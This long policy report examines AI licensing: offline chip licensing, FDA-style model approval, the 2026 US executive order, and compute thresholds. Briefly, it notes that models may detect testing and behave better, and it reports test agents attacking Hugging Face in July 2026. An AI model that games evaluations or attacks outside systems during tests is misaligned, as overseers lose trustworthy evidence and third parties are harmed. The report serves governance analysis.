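The stock of unlicensed chips would shrink only as the chips wore out or became obsolete, which O'Gara and colleagues assume takes about three years. Until licensing begins, every new shipment adds to that stock. Those chips could still carry out large training runs, so a regulator would need a registry and inspections for them in any case.

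### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Chip security usually protects the owner from outsiders. With offline licensing, the attacker may be the owner, who has the chip in its own building for years. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker could afford to break its protection. A "tamper-evident" chip may be breakable, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has broken its protection.

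Chips probably can't be made tamper-proof against a major government, which can use the same specialized laboratories that chipmakers use to study faulty chips. But Ansari argues that even a government could hardly afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time. He would therefore aim to make cheating cost companies and criminals more than complying, and to make cheating by governments detectable.

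The IAEA uses seals that show inspectors whether equipment has been tampered with. Inspectors could check chips for tampering in a similar way, and they wouldn't need to examine every one. If an operator had altered 1,000 of its 20,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time.

Inspecting for tampering only works if inspectors can get in, and in Iran they mostly can't. Some attacks might also leave no marks. A firmware flaw could let an owner unlock thousands of chips without opening any, and a saboteur at a factory could put a hidden weakness into an entire production run. Ansari considers factory sabotage the more serious threat from governments.

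### Nvidia's case against kill switches

A "kill switch" is a built-in control that lets someone else disable a chip. Nvidia rejected the idea in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and noted that its processors are also in MRI machines and air-traffic radar. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

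Its main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it was never widely adopted.

The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Unlike Clipper, which exposed what people said, an offline license reveals nothing about what a chip computes, and it needs no hidden connection. O'Gara and colleagues also propose publishing the mechanism's design so that buyers can check it, and exempting gaming cards and other lower-risk hardware. Most of the medical and traffic equipment Nvidia mentions could probably be exempt.

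Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is stronger. A thief with the authority's private key could issue licenses for any chip. An attacker who shut the authority down for long enough would stop every licensed chip as its allowance ran out, including chips that hospitals and banks rent from cloud companies. Longer allowances would give the authority more time to recover, but they would also slow a deliberate halt.

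Nvidia's post accepted monitoring software as long as it was optional and the customer controlled it. But the company has since required foreign neoclouds to use its tracking tool, TechRadar reported. Nvidia hasn't announced a kill switch, which would disable a chip rather than just track it. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 wouldn't require one, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

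### Who would hold the key?

Offline licensing would give the authority unusual power, because a chip stops working unless the authority issues it a new license. American law generally has the opposite default. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. With offline licensing, an AI company in a dispute with the authority could lose the use of its chips within a month, before any court heard the case. Congress could require the authority to keep issuing licenses during an appeal, but the authority would then lose much of the speed that makes the method attractive.

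The problem is worse between countries. The United States would probably control most of the licenses, at least at first, and could use them to pressure any country that depends on American chips. The IAEA has never had the power to switch off a member's reactors. Ansari notes that even the designers of the guarantee processor doubt that fully automatic enforcement is feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

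Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, for example two-thirds of an approved group. If six of nine had to sign, no single government could cut off a rival, but any four could still stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out what should happen when a regulator doesn't answer.

Foreign buyers' distrust also gave Nvidia a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, in addition to its technical one. Nvidia published its blog post shortly after China's cyber regulator questioned the company, and chief security officer David Reber Jr. wrote it to reassure regulators and the public, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

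Supporters of offline licensing reply that it could help sales, because governments might allow exports to customers they would otherwise refuse if the chips could be disabled later. This could appeal to a cloud company in a country that has no other source of advanced chips. It is much less likely to persuade a Chinese company that can buy a slower domestic chip that needs no foreign license.

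## Can a training run or a model be approved as a medicine is?

A chip that enforces a license can limit how much computing a developer does, but it can't determine whether the resulting model would help someone make a weapon or break into a bank. The FDA makes this kind of judgment about medicines. The lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and since 2023 researchers have worked out in some detail how such an agency would handle a frontier model.

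### The first proposals

Much of this work builds on *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper argues that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse, and copies spread quickly.

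Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to begin with safety standards and reporting duties, and to require licenses only for AI activities that could cause large-scale harm. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks justified.

To get a license to release a model, a developer would have to show that it met the standards. It would test the model for dangerous abilities, check how reliably the model follows instructions, let outside experts examine it, and keep watching for new risks after release. A license to develop a model would come earlier and mostly concern the developer's conduct. The developer might have to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues found precedents in the special certificates for experimental aircraft and in the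 federal program for dangerous pathogens, which makes laboratories register and accept inspections.

Two months later, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework, an outline for legislation. It would have made licenses conditional on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reports, and it would have let the regulator audit applicants. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests to release a model, so the bill is closer to compulsory testing than to a license. Congress has not passed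 it.

### Salvador's scheme, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) offers a much more detailed design, based mostly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the design of a new aircraft before the maker can sell it. The regulator in this design is a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" within the Department of Energy.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. While still deciding what to build, the developer consults the agency informally and reports how much compute it intends to use. Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs needs certification. The agency could also require a review of a slightly smaller model, or one with an unusual design.

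The developer then applies for permission to train. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. The developer must also predict how well the model will perform at several points during training. For example, it might predict that halfway through, the model will solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of hacking problems.

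Once the board approves, training begins. At the halfway point, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tests it. If the copy solves 48 percent of the problems, training continues. If it solves 70 percent, the developer has to revise its later predictions, and the board can demand tighter security or stop the run. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities has to install protection it doesn't need. Salvador expects these consequences to encourage honest predictions.

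Training takes months, and the agency uses that time to write the "certification basis", a list of everything the developer must demonstrate before release. The developer plans an experiment for each item and runs the experiments after training. The agency then checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a card stating where and how the developer may deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe.

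The agency could later order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024. A recall would work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for one with published weights.

The certification basis is the weakest part of the plan. Aviation rules can be very specific because engineers know what makes planes crash. For instance, a two-engine plane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it has reached 400 feet after takeoff. The FAA adds "special conditions" for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador wants AI requirements that are as specific and together cover every serious danger, but he doesn't propose a list. He also warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, and suggests that early versions rely more on general principles. That is sensible, but it would give the agency a lot of discretion,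 and developers would have little idea what they must prove.

### Drug trials and model evaluations

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations would play the part of clinical trials in a licensing system, but they differ from trials in most respects:

| | Drug trial | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | One substance at set doses | One version of a model, often with particular tools and safeguards |
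| Participants | Volunteers, then patients with the disease | The model, and testers who may pose as attackers |
| Comparison | A placebo or the existing treatment | Earlier models, human experts, or what people can do without the model |
| Standard | Benefits for a stated use that outweigh the risks | No common public standard |
| What approval certifies | The drug is safe and effective enough for that use | The model met a list of requirements for a stated form of release |
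| Changes after approval | The substance stays the same | Developers and users can modify the model or give it new tools |

The closest thing to a control group is a comparison with what people can do without the model. Anderljung and colleagues argue that an ability counts as dangerous only if the model makes harm significantly more likely than it already was. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, a tester should ask whether a search engine would have helped as much. The tester can check this by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which can use the model.

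Most evaluations have no human subjects at all. Testers put questions or tasks to the model and count its failures. This is cheap, and they can easily run thousands of tests, but the results say less about rare failures than the numbers suggest. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

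If users send a million similar requests a day, up to 1,000 daily failures would still be consistent with the test result. Drug trials have the same limitation, but patients don't normally try to provoke a side effect. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will rephrase the request until one version works, so a random sample of requests doesn't reliably show what a determined attacker could achieve.

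Approving a model would also certify less than approving a drug does. The FDA weighs a cancer drug's side effects against its benefits for people with that cancer. A general-purpose model might help a student with algebra and a criminal with fraud, and it has no single group of users whose benefits an agency could measure. A model license would therefore probably certify only that testers had looked for certain dangers and found them acceptably small.

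### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote a long history of the FDA's drug regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use that history to ask whether the same approach would suit frontier models. They call this approach "approval regulation", in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go further.

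In their view, the tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A company tests more thoroughly because it needs the approval, and it has a reason to be honest with the FDA because most of its future profits depend on drugs the agency has yet to review. That incentive could work well for AI companies, which earn most of their money from recent models.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The FDA regulates a molecule that stays the same wherever a patient takes it. An AI company can retrain a model, and its customers can connect it to new software, so it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. These changes also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but reports on a thousand differently modified models may not be comparable.

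The company that releases an AI product is often not the one that trained the model. A small firm might build a medical chatbot on somebody else's model and change its risks considerably, but lack the expertise or the access to test it properly. AI also has no profession comparable to the licensed doctors and pharmacists who stand between a drug company and its patients.

Carpenter and Ezell's most serious objection concerns uncertainty. The FDA mostly knows what to look for. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and doctors have decades of data on how often this happens and how serious the outcomes are. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks of this kind from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, even the list may be incomplete. "Red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, mainly finds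 the problems testers have thought of. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis too, but they didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices.

Tests can mislead because a model's training data may have included the questions, or because the model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against overreacting to uncertainty. In their view, the strictest possible rule isn't justified just because someone can imagine a model ending the world.

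Harm from AI can also spread. Liver damage from a drug doesn't pass from one patient to another, but a flaw in one widely used model could recur in hundreds of products built on it, and an attack by one system could disable others in several countries. National approval protects people much less when harm can spread this way, particularly if developers can move to a country with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international requirements would matter far more for AI than they do for medicines.

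A regulator would also have trouble seeing what developers do. Hospitals, ethics committees and outside statisticians know when a drug trial takes place, while an AI company can test a model privately and report only the results it likes. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further. Banks are supervised much more closely, but American government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners to do it.

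### What would make approval workable

Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that approval is impossible for AI. The FDA took most of a century to develop its present system, and its later demands for proof depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics made after 1906.

AI regulation could develop in a similar way to drug regulation. Registration and incident reports would show which harms actually occur. Researchers would have to agree on standard tests, and companies would have to give outsiders enough access to run them. A regulator could keep track of developers more easily if only a few large companies could afford to train frontier models. Cloud companies could also identify a developer that trains a large model without telling anyone. A chip registry and know-your-customer checks would therefore be useful for licensing models, even if they don't show whether a model is safe.

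The FDA's use of "surrogate endpoints" may be a helpful precedent. The agency often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, without waiting years to learn whether patients live longer. An AI regulator might similarly treat success in a simulated cyberattack as a sign of what a model could do in a real one. It would need evidence that the simulation predicts real attacks, just as the FDA needs evidence that tumor shrinkage predicts longer survival.

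Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning has a weakness. The sulfanilamide deaths led to a better law, but a country might not recover so easily from the worst AI accidents people fear. Their argument supports starting with lighter rules for most models, but it is less convincing for a model whose first failure could do irreversible damage.

### When must the license apply?

An unapproved drug is harmless until someone takes it, which is why the FDA controls clinical trials as well as sales. For an AI model, public release is often a poor marker of when the danger begins.

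In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

A license that applied only at release would not have covered that test. It could even make such accidents more likely, since applicants would have to run more tests of dangerous abilities. The equivalent of a patient's first dose comes when a developer gives a capable model tools and some possible route to the outside world. A regulator that wants to follow the drug model should require permission at that point and base it mainly on how well the developer has isolated the test.

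Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model could be stolen or used internally before release, which is a further reason to begin early. Salvador would require approval before training for similar reasons, although he suggests that the system might at first cover only release and add training later. That order looks wrong after the Hugging Face attack. Rules on security and testing are also easier to write than a complete definition of a safe model, so an agency could begin with them while evaluation methods improve.

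In September 2026, OpenAI tied the continuation of training runs to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In some countries, operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have to submit safety cases to a regulator. The approach suits AI better than a fixed checklist because the developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient. But a company that judges its own safety case can decide that the argument is good enough. The practice would become a license only if an outside agency had the power to reject the case and keep the training run stopped.

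### The American review system of 2026

The US government began considering reviews of models before release in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of an executive order would have required these reviews.

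Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the government's plans to the FDA. President Trump was due to sign an order about three weeks later, on May 21, but postponed it, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead in AI. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had each spoken to the president since the previous evening. By then the draft already asked companies only for voluntary access to their most capable models for the government, for 90 days before launch, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

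Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

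The FDA can stop a clinical trial, but the order gives the NSA no power to stop anything. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

The review is also much narrower than the FDA's. It covers cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses might not qualify for review. Görgen also objects to the choice of regulator. The FDA makes its rules in public, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas an intelligence agency keeps most of its work secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of what a model can break into would help attackers, but it is harder to see why the general procedure should be secret.

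The civilian alternative is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI before the June order. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for CAISI to test the most powerful models before release and for Congress to require such testing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

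The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that even which models it covers was still an open question.

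### Is this licensing?

The White House executive order on AI and cybersecurity does not formally require approval. A developer can refuse to take part and release its model anyway, and the order contains no penalty. But Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* concludes that the order appears designed to achieve much the same result as mandatory approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide for themselves which organizations could use their restricted cybersecurity models. In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the government now had to approve those organizations (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, the government can veto early access to at least two companies' models, and a veto is the main feature of a license.

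Companies also have reasons to agree to requests they could legally refuse. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the new system could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company would have difficulty showing that the government had treated it unfairly.

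Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, raises the same problem for models on general release. It left the market in 2026 and later returned, and the use of export controls in the episode is disputed. Section 3(c) doesn't settle that dispute, because it limits only what the order authorizes, not the government's other powers.

Export law is a poor foundation for licensing models because it regulates transfers to foreign countries and people, not model safety. A public chatbot has users all over the world, so a company that suddenly had to keep foreigners out might find it easier to withdraw the model altogether. Export controls could then act as a ban on release, and companies would have very little opportunity to challenge them in court. The legal basis for a general control is also weaker now that BIS has dropped its license requirement for exporting model weights.

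The American system therefore has some of a license's power but few of its safeguards. An FDA applicant knows what evidence the agency expects and receives a letter explaining any refusal. A developer whose partner list the White House quietly rejects may have no published rule to cite and no formal decision to appeal. The public also learns little, because a reviewed model carries no certificate listing what the government tested or found.

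## Is the amount of compute a stable thing to license?

A licensing agency must say in advance which models need its approval, and most laws and proposals use a compute threshold for this. Nuclear regulators also use thresholds, but theirs are fairly steady because they depend on physics. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, for example, has stayed the same for decades. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, falls every year because developers keep finding better ways to train models.

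### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model could pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains.

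The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOPs, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models that meet this threshold.

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's legislature also chose 10²⁶ in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. A milder California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 with the same threshold and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

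The rules differ in how easily somebody can change the number. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe the arrangements for the first three:

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | The European Commission |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 | The Secretary of Commerce |
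| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 | A new state office |
| California's 2026 law | 10²⁶ | In force | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The dollar condition in SB 1047 would have weakened the law over time. As computing gets cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would then have exempted it.

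### How fast the required compute falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, which gives a yearly factor of:

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8, or about 3

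The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the yearly reduction could be by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

More recent estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the factor at about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty. A researcher at MIRI estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers, so it makes sense that they save compute faster than the leaders do.

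Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, then three years later the same capability takes:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

The table repeats this for the other estimates. It also shows how many H100s could complete each run in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. The original run would need about 32,000.

| Yearly factor | FLOPs needed after three years | H100s needed for 90 days |
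|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | Less than 1 |

Even at a factor of 3, the new model would be below both the American and the European thresholds. At a factor of 6, its developer would also need far fewer than the roughly 750 H100s at which the November export rule applies. The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, since it implies that one chip could train a model to match a frontier model in about two weeks. A rate that holds while followers catch up with a recent model may not continue for three years.

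Progress is also less regular than a yearly factor suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which most language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. An agency that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year could be too strict for several years and then much too lax after one discovery.

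The same paper finds much smaller gains for small models, perhaps only 20-fold in total at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. That is mildly reassuring about hobbyists with a few chips, but a model that small takes one ten-billionth of the compute of the models the American thresholds cover.

### Up or down?

More efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, but the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, and no single threshold can track both trends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research center, reports that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 64 to 125. If the largest run started at 10²⁶ FLOPs, it would reach roughly 10²⁸, while matching the original run's capability would take only 3.7 × 10²⁴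 FLOPs.

Erben and colleagues recommend moving the threshold as the frontier advances. They would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOPs and review it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their main reason is that an agency has limited staff. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs, for several dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. They add that a capability may become less dangerous as society adapts, for example because defenders start using AI too.

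A threshold that rises with the frontier makes sense for finding out what new models can do, but it controls known dangers poorly. If a model that helps people design viruses needed a license in 2026, such a threshold would exempt an equally capable model in 2029, when many more developers could afford to train one. Erben and colleagues would rely mainly on other rules for such cases. Under one such rule in the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

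The Commission can revise the threshold without new legislation, but it has been slow to decide. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption of risk. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

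### What a training threshold misses

The total for one ordinary training run is easy to estimate. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a model needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

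6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. A developer knows both inputs before training starts, so it can tell whether it will need a license. But a model's abilities increasingly depend on computation outside that training run.

In distillation, a small model is trained on a large model's answers. The small model's own training run may be far below the threshold, even though the model would be much less capable without the large one. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, and Erben and colleagues would count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to the finished model's weights. Either approach works if one company trains both models. But a developer that collects answers from a competitor's chatbot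 usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used.

Models can also improve after training. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, solves harder problems when it spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. Better tools and a little further training help too. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with up to 1.5 × 10²⁶. An agency could allow for this by lowering its threshold, but lowering a threshold of 10²⁶ by a factor of 30, to about 3 × 10²⁴, would give it many more models to review. A limit on chips, such as the 12 million TPP in the November rule, at least applies whether the chips are used to train a model or to run it.

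Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't reduce its total compute, so the run would still legally cross the threshold, but it would be harder to notice. If a developer divided 10²⁶ FLOPs equally among ten cloud companies, each would see only 10²⁵. Slow connections between distant sites used to make this impractical. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and exchange results only every few hundred steps.

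A developer could also train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to watch for such tricks by monitoring compute use below the threshold.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can improve the model without repeating the original training run, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for Llama 3.1. SB 1047 would have treated a modified version as a new covered model only if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and cost more than $10 million, far more than most modifications need. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may warrant a lower threshold because nobody can recall them.

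Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips. Biden's lower threshold for biology was meant to cover specialized models, but it applied only to those trained "primarily" on biological data. A developer could have avoided it by adding enough ordinary text.

### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

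*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should stop using nuclear controls as a model for AI. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers already deliver them to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Finished models are software, which companies want to distribute widely.

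The commentary also argues that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas a slightly better AI model brings only a slightly larger advantage. If that is right, any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The commentary accepts that superintelligence might change this but calls the concept unproven.

The argument about copying is strong, and falling compute requirements strengthen it, but the commentary overstates the contrast with nuclear materials. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the technology to enrich it was scarce. Pakistan obtained that technology partly from centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Export controls delayed Pakistan's bomb without preventing it, and AI Frontiers accepts that chip controls can also gain time.

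The AI Frontiers commentary objects to controlling AI as if it were a scarce material, not to licensing in general. It lists the FDA, which runs one of the strictest licensing systems in the world, among the better models for AI.

Pistillo and colleagues agree that compute is an imprecise measure of danger, but they would use a compute threshold only as a first filter. A training run above it would trigger closer review, such as model evaluations, and the results would help determine what the developer must do next. The filter is useful because it works before the model exists, when there is nothing to test. If it flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money. Missing a dangerous one is worse, so Pistillo and colleagues would also consider other criteria and let an agency update the threshold quickly.

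This defense works well for reporting and testing duties like the EU's, but less well for a ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs regardless of how the model performs on tests. Such a ban depends entirely on the threshold, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

Some researchers have proposed adjusting thresholds automatically by using "effective compute", which corrects for efficiency gains much as economists correct prices for inflation. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs at 2023 efficiency would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ actual FLOPs in 2026, or to 4.6 × 10²² if efficiency grows sixfold each year. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, so developers and regulators could keep arguing about which figure is right.

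### How drug law adds new substances

Fixed quantities are a problem in drug law too. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of ten years for dealing in 1 kilogram of a mixture containing heroin, or 400 grams of one containing fentanyl. Fentanyl is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so the two weights are far from equally dangerous.

Drug law is better suited to handling new substances. Underground chemists can slightly alter a banned drug and sell a version that isn't on any schedule. In 1984, Congress let the government place such a drug in Schedule I temporarily to avoid an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The DEA must give 30 days' notice but can skip the full scientific and medical evaluation that permanent scheduling requires. The temporary order now lasts two years and can be extended for a third. An AI agency could use a similar power to require a license for a small model that proved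 unexpectedly dangerous, but the requirement would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers drugs that the DEA hasn't listed yet. The law treats a substance as a Schedule I drug if it is sold for human consumption and its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a Schedule I or II drug. Sellers responded with labels such as "bath salts" and "not for human consumption". The similarity test is also vague. In 1992, a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a stimulant called AET after expert chemists disagreed about whether it qualified.

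An AI version of this law could require a license for any model about as capable as one that already needs a license. That would cover efficient small models that a compute threshold misses. However, a developer might not know it needed a license until it had trained and tested the model, which is too late to apply rules on safe training.

Chemists were producing new variants of fentanyl faster than the DEA could list them, so in 2018 the agency temporarily scheduled the entire class. Congress extended that order several times and made the ban permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025. The law defines the class by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule, so a laboratory can tell whether a drug belongs to it without testing the drug's effects on people. Critics object that the class includes substances nobody has studied, some of which may be harmless or medically useful.

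Two models can have the same dangerous ability without having a similar structure, so an AI agency couldn't define a class in quite this way. It could instead define one by origin and require a license for every model fine-tuned or distilled from a licensed one, however little compute that took. To enforce this rule, the agency would need reliable records of where each model's starting weights and training data came from.

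## What do licensing regimes cost, and whom do they favor?

Each additional model that an agency requires a license for means another application, which takes staff time and adds fees and delay. Drug companies and reactor designers have dealt with these burdens for decades, so their figures give some idea of what AI developers could expect.

### The price of approving a drug

In fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the FDA charges $4,600,753 to review a new drug that needs clinical data. After approval, the company pays $416,857 a year for each strength of the drug, up to five, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The agency can waive the review fee for a small company's first application, and it doesn't charge the fee for most rare-disease drugs.

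Producing the evidence needed for a drug's approval costs far more than the review. Olivier Wouters and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that a new drug typically costs about $985 million to develop, including the money spent on drugs that fail. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi's group estimated an average above $2.5 billion, using data that drug companies supplied confidentially. Even at the lower estimate, the application fee is less than half a percent of the total.

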